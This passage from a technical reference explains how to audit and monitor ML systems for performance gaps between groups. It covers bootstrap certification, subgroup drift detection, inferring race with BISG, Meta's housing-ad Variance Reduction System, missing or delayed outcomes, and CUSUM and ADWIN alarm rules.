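An auditor may want to certify that some groups are well served, or flag groups that are not. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that these claims need different standards. A false flag leads to an unnecessary investigation, whereas a false certificate may stop anyone from looking further. They limit the chance of even one false certificate, but for flags they limit only the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong.

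To certify groups, they use the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test cases, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate how far each group's gap has moved from its original value, adjusted for the group's size.
3. Record the largest movement among all the groups.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times and find the value that 95% of the largest movements stay below.
5. Use that value to set an upper limit on every group's gap, and certify the groups whose limit is within the tolerance margin.

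Because step 3 uses the largest movement, the limits hold for all groups at once, but many well-served groups are left without a certificate. In one simulation with 90% limits, the method certified 15% of the groups that should have been certified when there were 100 test cases, and 74% when there were 1,600. The guarantee is also only approximate in small samples. With 100 cases, all the limits held in 84% of trials rather than the intended 90%.

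Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to flag groups. If there are too many possible groups to list, they suggest fitting a decision tree to half of the data and testing the resulting groups on the other half. They searched combinations of race, sex and age in COMPAS records for 6,781 defendants, looking for false positive rates more than 5 points above average. The procedure flagged nearly every group under 25, which suggests that the disparity ProPublica reported by race also affects young defendants more generally. It also flagged women, especially young women, for low precision. Northpointe had defended the tool by pointing to its similar precision across races, but its precision differed between men and women.

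*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) develops flagging further, with a test for groups whose gap falls outside an acceptable range in either direction.

### Following the groups after release

A model that works well for a group at release may later get worse for that group. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2025) proposes listing the groups during training and monitoring all of them once the model is in use. Its program, DriftInspector, keeps every combination of attributes that covers at least a chosen share of the training data. With a minimum of 1%, a US census dataset of 48,842 people yields 192,099 overlapping groups.

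As true outcomes arrive, the program calculates each group's accuracy in a recent window and a reference window. It divides the difference by its standard error and reports the group if the result exceeds 5. The cut-off has to be this high because there are so many groups. At a cut-off of 2, chance alone would flag about 8,700 of them in each comparison, while at 5 it would flag about 0.1 on average.

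The researchers tested DriftInspector by reversing outcomes for some members of a randomly chosen group in the census data. It missed 15% of these planted changes, while the best of seven detectors that watch overall accuracy missed 25%, with a similar rate of false alarms. The advantage was greatest for small groups, because a change that affects a tenth of the population or more also noticeably affects overall accuracy. The test favours DriftInspector somewhat, because the affected groups were combinations of the same attributes that it monitors.

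Its reports need interpretation, because one change affects many overlapping groups. In a test on photographs of faces, the researchers blurred images of young people with wavy hair, lipstick and big lips. That group ranked 17th, and many of the groups above it were narrower versions of it. A reviewer should look for what the top groups have in common before treating them as separate problems. The list also excludes groups that were too rare in training, even if they become common later.

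### How often the methods recover planted failures

Nobody knows the full set of failing groups in real data, so researchers plant failing groups and test whether a method finds them. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, compared four methods on a public benchmark. They looked at the ten cases that each method placed most firmly in a group and counted how many belonged to the planted group.

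| Method | Failure from a misleading correlation | Failure in a rare group | Failure from wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD (Yu and colleagues) | 47% | 61% | 61% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |

MCSD searches for cases that have large errors and are close neighbours in the internal representation. Even with this method, about four to five of the ten most typical cases came from outside the planted group.

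Konforti and colleagues report higher figures for their own method, CB-SLICE, which scored 78% to 100% on four image datasets. Domino scored 41% to 86% on the same datasets, and plain clustering that ignored errors scored 5% to 21%. But CB-SLICE works only with models that first predict named concepts, such as "blond hair", and then use those concepts to make the final prediction. The concepts in these tests included the features that caused the planted failures, which gave CB-SLICE help that an auditor searching for an unknown cause would not have.

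A cluster's ten most typical cases can also make it look more uniform than it is. In one test on photographs of birds, 72% of the ten most typical cases in Domino's clusters belonged to the planted groups, but only 17% of the full clusters did. The researchers also used the planted groups to pick the best-matching cluster, whereas an auditor would have to choose among up to 20 clusters without knowing those groups.

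Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, added two artificial marks to chest X-rays so that a model would learn to associate them with disease. An analysis that used information about only one mark missed the larger performance gaps caused by the other. Clustering found those gaps without information about either mark, although such marks are probably easier to find than subtle differences between patients.

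On unaltered X-rays, the 2026 study found a cluster with 61% accuracy, while the worst group defined by recorded attributes had 80%. This comparison overstates the benefit of clustering. In the 61% cluster, the model flagged 98% of the patients with enlarged hearts and 98% of those without. Because the clustering used the model's predictions, it could group flagged images together, and almost all the images in this cluster were ones the model flagged. The cluster's accuracy is therefore mostly a measure of how often those flags were correct. Without this cluster, the lowest accuracy was 76%, much closer to the 80% found using recorded attributes.

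### Deciding whether a group is worth acting on

A discovered group is most useful if staff can recognise its members before the system makes a prediction. They can do this for patients with pacemakers, but not for "patients whom the model flagged". The gap in error rates should also persist in held-out cases and exceed the tolerance margin, and the error should be one that harms people.

Another check is to repeat the search with different tools. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced their general image model with one trained on biomedical data, the clusters changed. One now consisted of older patients, several were linked to lung disease, and a cluster of men with a high body mass index disappeared. A low-accuracy cluster with many pacemakers appeared both times, which makes it a better candidate for investigation, but only 200 of the test images had labels for pacemakers, and the cluster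 also contained other patients.

Specialists should then compare images from the group, including correctly classified ones, with images from outside it. They may recognise something that nobody recorded, such as the way patients were positioned. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that discovered groups can remain hard to interpret clinically, and some of the X-ray clusters did. Bissoto and colleagues would still send such cases to a specialist instead of relying on the model, and use the group as a difficult test for later versions. That is reasonable if the high error rate persists in new cases, since a patient can benefit from a specialist's review before anyone knows why the model fails.

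## Obtaining group membership and true outcomes from a live system

To measure error rates by group, an analyst needs the system's prediction for each case, the person's group and the outcome. A good test set contains all three. In live use, the logs contain the prediction, but often nobody has recorded the group and nobody yet knows the outcome. Before release, an organisation should plan how to obtain both, because some methods have to be in place when the first case arrives.

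### Ways to learn who belongs to which group

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking everyone | People describe themselves | Some decline, perhaps more in one group |
| Linking to another record, such as a health register | Needs no new questions | Some people have no match, and categories may be old or coarse |
| Surveying a random sample | Collects sensitive data on few people | Includes few members of small groups |
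| Inferring from name and address | Covers almost everyone | Makes errors that distort the gap, and works for few attributes |

When an organisation asks people which group they belong to, the timing can affect the gap it measures. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants from group A and 60% from group B, a gap of 20 points. It asks for their group after announcing the decision, and 90% of successful applicants answer but only half of the rejected ones do. Among those who answer, the approval rates are 88% and 73%, so the gap appears to be 15 points. The lender can avoid this problem by asking on the application form and keeping the answers from the people who decide.

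Linking applicants to another record that lists their group can fail more often for people who have moved or changed their names. The group listed there may also be a clerk's guess. A lender can compare approval rates for matched and unmatched applicants to see whether the missing matches are likely to affect the results.

A survey gives good data but covers few people. If B makes up 20% of applicants, a random sample of 500 will include about 100 of its members, and the interval for the lender's gap will extend about 10 points either way. In the EU, the lender would also need a legal basis for processing sensitive data such as ethnicity, whichever method it used.

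### How errors in inferred race change the measured gap

The usual way to infer race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. If 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the rest to group A, the odds that the applicant belongs to B are 3 to 7. If the share of B's members who live in the applicant's area is four times the share of A's members who do, the odds become 12 to 7, a probability of 63%. This calculation assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group.

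Analysts often use a cut-off to turn the probability into a label. If the cut-off is 50%, this applicant counts as a member of B. If it is 70%, the applicant has no label and drops out of the analysis.

Some labels will be wrong. Suppose the lender has 8,000 applicants from A and 2,000 from B, and the method mislabels 400 members of A and 600 members of B. The effect on the gap depends on which applicants are mislabeled.

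| | Approval rate, labelled A | Approval rate, labelled B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels correct | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Errors unrelated to approval | 78.5% | 64.4% | 14 points |
| Errors linked to neighbourhood | 81.2% | 52.2% | 29 points |

In the middle row, the errors mix the two groups, which makes them look more alike. The bottom row shows the result if the method mistakes members of B for members of A mainly when they live in richer areas, where 80% of them get a loan. The people still labelled B are then poorer than B as a whole. The 400 mislabelled members of A live in poorer areas and have an approval rate of 55%, which widens the gap further. Inferred labels can therefore make a gap look smaller or larger than it is, and the measured figures alone are not enough to tell which has happened.

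An analyst can avoid the cut-off by counting the applicant above as 0.63 of a member of B and 0.37 of a member of A. This measures the gap in approval rates correctly if the probabilities are accurate and the lender treats people with the same surname and area alike, whatever their group. If the lender approves members of B less often than members of A with the same surname and area, the method understates the gap. This is a serious weakness because direct discrimination would produce that pattern of approvals.

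### Bounds and validation samples

Bounds are the smallest and largest gaps consistent with what the analyst knows. In the middle row of the table, the lender approved 1,160 of the 1,800 people labelled B and 6,440 of the 8,200 labelled A. Suppose the lender knows from outside research that 1,400 of the people labelled B and 600 of those labelled A really belong to B, but doesn't know which ones.

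If as many of the refusals as possible went to members of B, B's approval rate would be 38%, or 47.5 points below A's. If as many of the approvals as possible went to them instead, it would be 88%, or 15 points above A's. The labels alone therefore cannot establish which group has the higher approval rate. The range narrows if we assume that the lender approves members of B no more often than members of A with the same label. A's rate must then be at least 9 points higher than B's. The range also narrows when most of the inferred probabilities are close to 0 or 100%.

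The lender can learn more from a validation sample, in which it asks a random sample of its own applicants for their group and compares the answers with the inferred labels. The comparison shows how often the labels are wrong and whether mislabelled people have different approval rates from correctly labelled people.

The lender needs both facts. In the example, 78% of people labelled B belong to B, as do 7% of those labelled A. If errors are unrelated to approval, dividing the measured gap by the difference between these shares, about 0.70, gives the true gap of 20 points. In the bottom row of the table, the same correction would turn a gap of 29 points into one of 41, even further from the truth. To avoid this, the lender has to estimate the approval rate of mislabelled people separately. A random sample of 500 would include only about 30 members of B labelled as A, so the sample may need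 to be larger. The result also depends on respondents being similar to non-respondents.

### Protecting people's data

A monitoring team needs totals for each group, and it can often get them without seeing which group each person belongs to. A separate team or outside body can hold the group data and return only counts. If two organisations hold different parts of the data, secure multiparty computation lets them calculate joint totals from encrypted records without showing each other the originals.

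Totals can still expose someone in a very small group. Withholding small counts prevents this, but it hides the groups that are hardest to monitor. Differential privacy instead adds random noise, so that removing any one person's record would barely change the probability of any published result. The noise distorts rates most for small groups. If it typically changes the number of detected cases by five, a true positive rate based on 40 people moves by 12.5 percentage points, while one based on 4,000 people moves by about 0.1.

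### Meta's housing advertisements

A legal case over housing ads led Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to use inferred race to monitor a very large system. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the US government alleged in June 2022 that the algorithms choosing who saw these ads relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts bids in the auctions that decide which ad a person sees.

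"Variance" here compares each group's share of the times Meta displayed the ad with its share of all ads that Meta displayed in the previous 30 days to people eligible to see this one. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between those shares. If men account for 50% of the ad's displays but 60% of all ads displayed to eligible people, and women account for 50% and 40%, the variance is 10%. The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads whose variance had to stay within 5% and within 10%.

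Meta records the sex that users report but not their race, which it estimates with BISG, a 50% cut-off and differential privacy. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviews the results, gives these figures for ads displayed at least 300 times between May and August 2024.

| Share of ads within the limit | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
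| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, although about one ad in six still had a variance above 10% for estimated race. For September to December 2023, Guidehouse had reported lower figures for estimated race, 81.3% and 58.8%. Part of the difference may come from a 2024 change to include ads that had started running before the reporting period.

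On artificial data without privacy noise, raising the cut-off from 50% to 60% increased the share of ads within the 10% limit from 78.1% to 80.5%, but reduced the share within the 5% limit from 53.5% to 52.2%. That 2.4-point increase is about two-thirds of the margin by which Meta met its 10% target for race. Privacy noise hardly changed the average variance, but one artificial ad's variance ranged from 3.1% to 14.1% across 30 runs on the same data.

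The calculation left out some people, including users who had not given their sex as male or female and those in areas with fewer than 100 adults. For 1.67% of ads, the display counts by sex and by race differed by more than 20%. Guidehouse sensibly recalculated the results as if every such ad had failed, and the share of ads within the 10% limit for race fell only to 83.0%.

A larger gap is that the review did not establish whether Meta's inferred labels were accurate. Guidehouse compared them with labels it produced by the same method. The two sets agreed closely, but both could contain the same errors. If BISG correctly labelled 70% of a group and wrongly added 5% of everyone else, a real difference of 15 points in the group's share of displays would appear as less than 10, provided the errors were unrelated to who saw the ad. A validation sample of users who reported their own race would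 show whether this was happening.

Outside researchers avoided some of these problems by choosing people whose race they already knew. For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) built audiences from North Carolina voter records, arranged so that a recipient's location indicated their race. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as hair care, and declared one ad in each pair as housing to switch on Meta's mitigation system. Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 relevant pairs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. The researchers estimated the baseline from the ads that used the system, which biases the comparison somewhat in the system's favour. However, the Black share of the hair product ad's audience fell from 60–65% without the system to 43–44% with it, and this change does not depend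 on the baseline.

With the system on, audiences were more equal, but ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of the six hair-product pairs, the ad reached fewer people in both groups. The official measure cannot detect the drop in reach because it counts displays instead of people. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.

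Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit, which have no published targets. When the researchers declared the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55–60% Black. Monitoring the housing ads would not have revealed this difference.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues) lists limited access to labels as one reason AI health systems are hard to monitor. Sometimes the organisation only has to wait for the labels. A lender that uses two-year repayment records, for example, can only check decisions it made at least two years ago.

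The delay before outcomes are known can also create a false gap between groups. Suppose 10% of borrowers in both group A and group B default within two years, half of them in the first six months. If A's loans are two years old and B's are six months old, the records will show default rates of 10% and 5%. The lender should compare loans of the same age. It can use an early sign such as a missed payment, but only if that sign predicts default equally well in both groups.

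Some outcomes never appear, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan. Suppose a lender's system flags 300 of 1,000 applicants from group B as likely to default, and the lender refuses them. Of the 700 it approves, 70 default. If none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the system's true positive rate is zero. If all of them would have, the system caught 300 of 370 defaulters, or 81%. The records are consistent with any rate in between.

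A benefits agency that investigates only flagged claims learns how many flags were wrong, so it can compare precision between groups. But it does not learn how many cases the system missed.

### Outcomes that change because of the prediction

Other outcomes change because someone acts on the prediction. For example, groups A and B might each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 would become ill without help. In each group, the system flags 160 of those 200 and 80 who would stay well. Nurses contact every flagged patient in A, which prevents half of the illnesses among those patients, but they have no time to contact anyone in B. The records then show the following.

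| | Group A, with help | Group B, without help |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 24% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 67% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 18% | 10% |
| Precision | 33% | 67% |

The system appears to work worse for A, the group that benefited from it. It is equally good at identifying who needs help in both groups, but 80 patients in A whom it correctly flagged now count as false alarms. A model retrained on these records would underestimate A's risk, which could start a feedback loop.

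Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, prove that this can happen even if the population stays exactly the same. Let *π* be the probability that someone acts on a case, *μ*₀ its risk without action and *μ*₁ its risk with action. The risk that appears in the records is:

observed risk = (1 − *π*) × *μ*₀ + *π* × *μ*₁

A new system is supposed to change decisions, so it changes *π*. The same features then lead to a different observed risk. This is the second form of drift described earlier, but here the organisation has caused it. Error rates and precision can shift because they depend on observed outcomes, and a gap between groups can open if decisions change more for one group. The more the system influences decisions, the larger these shifts can be. The share of people flagged stays the same because it depends only on their features.

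Mishler and Dalmasso illustrate this with simulated loan applicants. A model uses income to predict who will own a home, and loans make ownership more likely. At first its predictions are equally reliable for both sexes. Lenders then approve more loans for one sex among applicants predicted not to own a home. Under the simulation's assumptions, about 55% of those negative predictions are correct at the start. If every such applicant of that sex received a loan, the share would fall to about 19% for that sex and stay at 55% for the other.

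Their solution is to judge predictions against the outcome under a baseline decision, such as no treatment. By that standard, the true positive rate in the nursing example is 80% in both groups. But nobody can observe the baseline outcome of a patient who received help, so someone has to estimate it. Actual outcomes still matter. In the example, 12% of A and 20% of B became ill, and this difference should prompt the organisation to ask why B received no help.

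### Choosing cases for experts to label

If experts can establish the true outcome by reviewing a case, as with an X-ray or a benefit claim, the organisation can send them a random sample. The sample must include cases the system did not flag, and the experts should not see the system's prediction. The method assumes that they judge both groups equally well. It cannot show whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan.

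A simple random sample can waste effort when the outcome is rare. The organisation can instead check a larger share of flagged cases, as long as it records each case's chance of selection. It then weights each checked case by one divided by that chance. In this example, the system has flagged 1,000 of 10,000 cases from one group.

| | Cases | Checked | Outcome found | Weight | Estimated total with the outcome |
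|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 450 | 9 | 20 | 180 |

The estimated true positive rate is 600 out of 780, or 77%. Without the weights it would be 300 out of 309, or 97%, because the sample contains so few unflagged cases. Unweighted figures can also create a false gap between groups. If the organisation checked 20% of the unflagged cases in a second group with the same error rates, it would expect to find 36 missed cases and calculate an unweighted rate of 89%, eight points lower than in the first group.

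The weights remove this bias but leave much uncertainty. Chance could easily have produced 5 or 15 missed cases instead of 9, which would have made the estimate 86% or 67%. The method also requires every case to have some chance of selection. If staff choose cases because they look suspicious, nobody knows the right weights.

### Leaving some cases untouched

A lender can find out directly whether refused applicants would have defaulted by approving a few people it would normally refuse. Suppose it lends to 30 of the 300 flagged applicants from B, chosen at random, and 12 default. At that rate, about 120 of the 300 would have defaulted, so the system caught roughly 120 of 190 defaulters, a true positive rate of 63%. The 95% interval, from about 51% to 71%, is wide but much more useful than the earlier range of zero to 81%.

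Leaving cases untouched can harm people. The 12 borrowers who default may be left with debts and a damaged credit record. A lender can reduce the harm by keeping the loans small, or by choosing only applicants close to the cut-off, though it then learns nothing about those further away. It would be much harder to justify withholding a treatment known to work from a high-risk patient, or releasing a defendant judged dangerous, just to measure a false positive rate.

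Random selection is easier to justify when there is not enough help for everyone. If nurses can contact only half of the flagged patients, a lottery among those with similar needs is defensible, and the outcomes of patients not selected show what happens without help. Another option is to withhold the prediction instead of the help. In the child protection trial that Grimon and Mills reported, some teams received the tool while others worked as before. Such a trial measures the tool's effect on decisions and outcomes, but when staff act on a case, it still doesn't show what would have happened if they hadn't. An ethics board should approve any of these designs in advance and set a point at which the organisation must stop.

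### Estimating baseline outcomes from ordinary records

When random assignment is impossible, an analyst can try to estimate what would have happened without treatment. One way is to fit a model to untreated patients and use it to predict the baseline risk of treated patients. Another is to weight each untreated patient by one divided by their estimated chance of going untreated. The labelling example used similar weights, but here the analyst has to estimate the chances.

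Both approaches assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose nurses choose patients for treatment because they sound unwell on the telephone, but do not record how they sounded. The untreated patients will be healthier than their records suggest, so the analyst will underestimate the baseline risk of the treated ones. If nurses do this more often in one group, the estimated gap between groups will also be wrong.

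The analyst also needs some untreated patients of every relevant kind. If nurses contact everyone over 80, the analyst has no untreated patients in that age group for comparison. One patient's treatment must also not affect another's outcome, as it would with an infectious disease. The analyst can check the data for missing comparisons but cannot prove that every important factor was recorded, so it is worth calculating how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to remove the gap. Leaving a small, randomly chosen group untreated provides a better check, where this is ethically acceptable.

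### What can be checked without outcomes

While outcomes are missing, an organisation can compare the share of each group that the system flags. A sudden change in one group's rate deserves investigation, especially if the mix of applicants has stayed the same. But the flag rate depends only on how many scores cross the cut-off, so it can stay the same even when scores on either side change.

*FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) compares groups by their scores, so it requires neither outcomes nor a cut-off. It ranks the scores within each group, divides them into equal bins, such as tenths, and in each bin subtracts one group's average score from the other's. The result is in the same units as the prediction.

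They tested the program on an artificial model that predicts salaries. On the second day, a simulated software fault recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree. The average difference between women's and men's predicted salaries went from $156 to −$8,677. With the published mix of degrees, the fault should have lowered women's average by only about $4,000, so the exact figure is doubtful. Checks on the share of each sex with predicted salaries above $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000 mostly raised no alarm. At $100,000, women's share was 8.3 points lower, but the alarm required a difference of 20 points. A smaller tolerance would have caught the fault, so the test does not show that flag rates are useless.

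None of these comparisons shows whether predictions are correct. In the invented system from the start of this reference, 170 of the 1,000 members of group B received a flag, including 80 of the 100 with the outcome. If a fault shuffled the scores at random within the group, the flag rate and the distribution of scores would stay the same, but the true positive rate would fall from 80% to about 17%. Conversely, scores can differ between groups because the groups' risks differ. Ghosh and colleagues recommend using their measure alongside ones based on outcomes.

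Overrides, where staff reject the system's advice, depend on human judgement. If caseworkers reverse 20% of flags in one group and 5% in another, the system may be making more mistakes in the first group, or the staff may be treating it more leniently. Blind review of a random sample of accepted and rejected flags can help distinguish between the two explanations.

Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, such as a form that rejects certain names. The number of complaints is a poor measure of the gap between groups, because people complain only if they know about a decision and believe that complaining will help. If 100 people in group A and 300 in group B suffer a wrong decision, but 10% of those in A complain and only 2% in B, the organisation will receive 10 complaints from A and 6 from B.

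## Detecting a change in the gap between groups over time

Once an organisation can match each prediction to a group and an outcome, it can measure the gap between groups every month. The measured gap will rise and fall by chance even if the system serves both groups as well as before. The monitoring team therefore needs a rule for deciding which changes to act on. With any such rule, reducing false alarms means taking longer to detect a real change.

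### The monitoring plan

The team should write its plan before the system goes live. A hypothetical screening system handles 10,000 cases a month, 5% of them from the smaller of two patient groups. In both groups, 8% of patients have the disease, and the system detects it in 80% of those who have it.

| Decision | Example for the screening system |
|---|---|
| Measure | True positive rate, because a missed case does the most harm |
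| Groups | The two patient groups, plus groups defined by clinic and scanner maker |
| Baseline | The gap in the tests before release, here zero |
| Tolerance margin | 5 percentage points |
| Window | One month, with a running total for the year |
| Authority | The medical director may stop the system, and a named deputy may do so in the director's absence |

Ardic and Dinc recommend monitoring technical groups as well as demographic ones. They suggest reviewing the figures monthly in routine use, and more often for high-risk tools or after an update. Their plan also names who watches the figures, who has the authority to act, whom that person must consult and who must be told. Nobody has yet validated these templates in practice.

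The gap between groups can exceed the tolerance margin without ever changing from its baseline. For example, a system that starts with a gap of 8 points and stays there has been over a 5-point margin since the first day, but a monitoring plan that checks only for change would never raise an alarm.

The limits also have to fit the number of cases. Ardic and Dinc give the example of a tool that uses CT scans to judge whether a narrowed heart artery restricts blood flow. In their example, precision should stay between 75% and 85%, and a fall below 72% over at least 50 consecutive cases might trigger a formal investigation. If those are 50 flagged cases and the true precision stays at 80%, chance alone will put the measured precision below 72% about 6% of the time. Over twelve separate batches of 50, the team would have a 53% chance of at least one needless investigation. Ardic and Dinc do say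 teams should read such limits alongside confidence intervals and minimum sample sizes.

### How much one window can show

A 95% interval for the gap between two rates, *r*₁ and *r*₂, extends this far either side of the measured value:

1.96 × √(*r*₁(1 − *r*₁)/*n*₁ + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)/*n*₂)

In the screening example, a month brings 500 patients from the smaller group, of whom 40 have the disease. The other group has 760 patients with the disease. The table also gives the interval for the gap in flag rates, assuming a false positive rate of 10%. (For a single month, Wilson's method would give a slightly better interval.)

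| Window | Patients with the disease, smaller group | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in flag rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 40 | ±12.7 points | ±3.3 points |
| Quarter | 120 | ±7.3 points | ±1.9 points |
| Half-year | 240 | ±5.2 points | ±1.3 points |
| Year | 480 | ±3.7 points | ±0.9 points |

One month of data measures the gap in flag rates more precisely than a year of data measures the gap in true positive rates, but flag rates cannot show whether the flags are correct.

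Measuring a change in the gap is harder still, because the baseline has its own error. The change from one month to the next has an interval of ±18 points. Using the whole previous year as the baseline reduces this to about ±13.

Longer windows give narrower intervals but dilute recent changes. Suppose the system starts to miss more cases in the smaller group in October, opening a gap of 10 points. The gap for the calendar year will average only 2.5 points, well within its margin of error. The monthly figures from October on will be closer to 10, but each is too uncertain to show on its own that the gap has changed.

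If the team tests every month at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With five independent groups, the chance rises to 95%. Applying the Bonferroni rule to the twelve months brings the yearly chance for one group back to about 5%, but widens the monthly interval from ±12.7 to ±18.6 points.

### Separate windows with intervals

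The simplest monitoring method recalculates the gap and its interval in each window. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes a commercial example, Amazon SageMaker Clarify, which recalculates bias measures on a schedule and sends an alert when the interval falls outside an allowed range.

This rule is easy to explain, and it produces few false alarms if the whole interval has to lie outside the range. But it is slow to raise an alert when a group is small. With a margin of 5 points, the screening system's measured gap would have to reach nearly 20 points in one month to cause an alert. A true gap of 10 points would cause one in about one month in ten.

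Separate windows work better for flag rates. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) describes a monitoring service tested on US census records in batches of 1,000. The intervals for the gap in flag rates were 6.7 to 10.9 points wide. Only some batches triggered an alert, and the researchers thought the service was responding to genuine variation. However, the records all come from a single point in time, so differences between batches cannot show that the service detects change over time.

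In the same test, the largest gap fell from 33.0 to 28.8 points when the service ignored groups with fewer than 500 records. The gap fell because this excluded two groups of about 300 people, though their treatment had not improved.

### Cumulative sum charts

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from one window to the next. The team sets a baseline gap, an allowance for ordinary variation and an alarm limit. After each window it calculates:

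new total = max(0, old total + measured gap − baseline gap − allowance)

The total resets to zero whenever it would become negative, so a run of good months cannot hide a later problem. In the screening example, the baseline is zero, and the team might choose an allowance of 5 points and an alarm limit of 13.

| Month | Measured gap | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 |
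| 4 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 11 | 17 (alarm) |

No single month here would fail a separate test at ±12.7 points, but three high months in a row are enough for an alarm.

Two figures describe how well such a chart performs: the average time between false alarms and the average delay before it detects a real change. The next table gives estimates of both for the screening system. They count only gaps that disadvantage the smaller group and assume that the monthly errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6.5 points.

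| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| One month above 12.7 points | 40 months | 3.0 months |
| Running total above 9 | about 40 months | 2.5 months |
| Running total above 13 | about 105 months | 3.3 months |
| Running total above 20 | about 580 months | 4.7 months |

With a limit of 13, the chart takes only slightly longer than the monthly test to detect the gap and raises less than half as many false alarms.

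These figures depend on knowing the baseline and the normal variation, which a team has to estimate. Roy and colleagues tested what happens when the estimates come from a short period. They simulated 16 disease-prediction tasks in each of three artificial populations, for 48 runs. In each run, the chart compared patients who had Medicaid or no insurance with commercially insured patients, in windows of 1,200. It tracked the gap in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever was larger. After 20 windows, the researchers made the model miss more cases among the Medicaid and uninsured patients. They set the alarm limit as a multiple of the standard deviation in eight baseline windows.

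| Alarm limit | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 |

The average delay leaves out changes the chart never detected, so it makes the strict limits look better than they are. At the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three populations, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The population with most of the misses had the noisiest baseline, so the rule gave it the highest alarm limit. Raising or lowering the multiple would not have solved both problems. Roy and colleagues conclude that a limit tuned on one population may not suit another, and that each organisation should set its own from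 local data.

Eight windows are also too few to estimate the standard deviation well. The estimate is typically wrong by about a quarter, which is enough to change the false alarm rate severalfold. A team with a longer history should use it.

Narla's chart uses a fixed reference of 11 points (a conventional 10 plus an allowance of 1) instead of an estimated baseline. It adds up any excess of the flag-rate gap over that reference and raises an alarm when the total passes 10. Narla applied it to 21 combinations of model and dataset after a correction meant to equalise flag rates, then simulated a partial return of the original gap. Nine models triggered the alarm within two steps because the correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points. Another five triggered it seven or eight steps into the simulated change. The other seven never did, including one whose gap peaked near 13 points.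 A constant gap of 13 adds only 2 points per step, so it would take six steps to trigger the alarm.

Some of those early alarms also show why a plan needs a minimum group size. The test data for one criminal justice model included a single Native American defendant, and groups of fewer than 30 people determined the size of the gap in six of the nine cases. Without those groups, one of the six gaps would have been 7.8 points, below the limit.

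### Adaptive windows

A team that fixes the window in advance has to guess how fast the system will change. Adaptive windowing, usually in the form of an algorithm called ADWIN, lets the data set the length. The window grows while the results look stable. After each new case, the program tries many ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If their averages differ by more than a cut-off, it discards the older part. For *n*₀ older and *n*₁ newer cases, the cut-off is:

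√((1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁) / 2 × ln(4*n*/δ))

Here *n* is the total number of cases and δ is the accepted chance of a false cut. The logarithm corrects for testing many splits.

*Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams* (2023) uses ADWIN to track accuracy and fairness, with two alarm levels. At the lower level, a warning, the program starts collecting cases in a new window, which replaces the old one if the higher level is reached. This gives the developer recent cases for correcting the model.

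The method suits large volumes of data. Suppose the program monitors the true positive rate in the smaller screening group with δ at 5%. Halfway through a year's 480 cases, the rate falls by 10 points. The cut-off for comparing the two halves is 21 points, so the method does not detect the drop. Detecting it would take about 1,200 cases before the change and 1,200 after it, and the cases after the change would take two and a half years to collect. In the larger group, with 760 cases a month, collecting them would take less than two months.

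Windows of different lengths can distort the gap between groups. If the larger group's window covers the last two months and the smaller group's covers the last two years, the program is comparing different periods. A team should calculate both rates over the same dates before it reports a gap. Also, δ limits the chance of a false cut at each step, not over the life of the system.

### Runtime monitors

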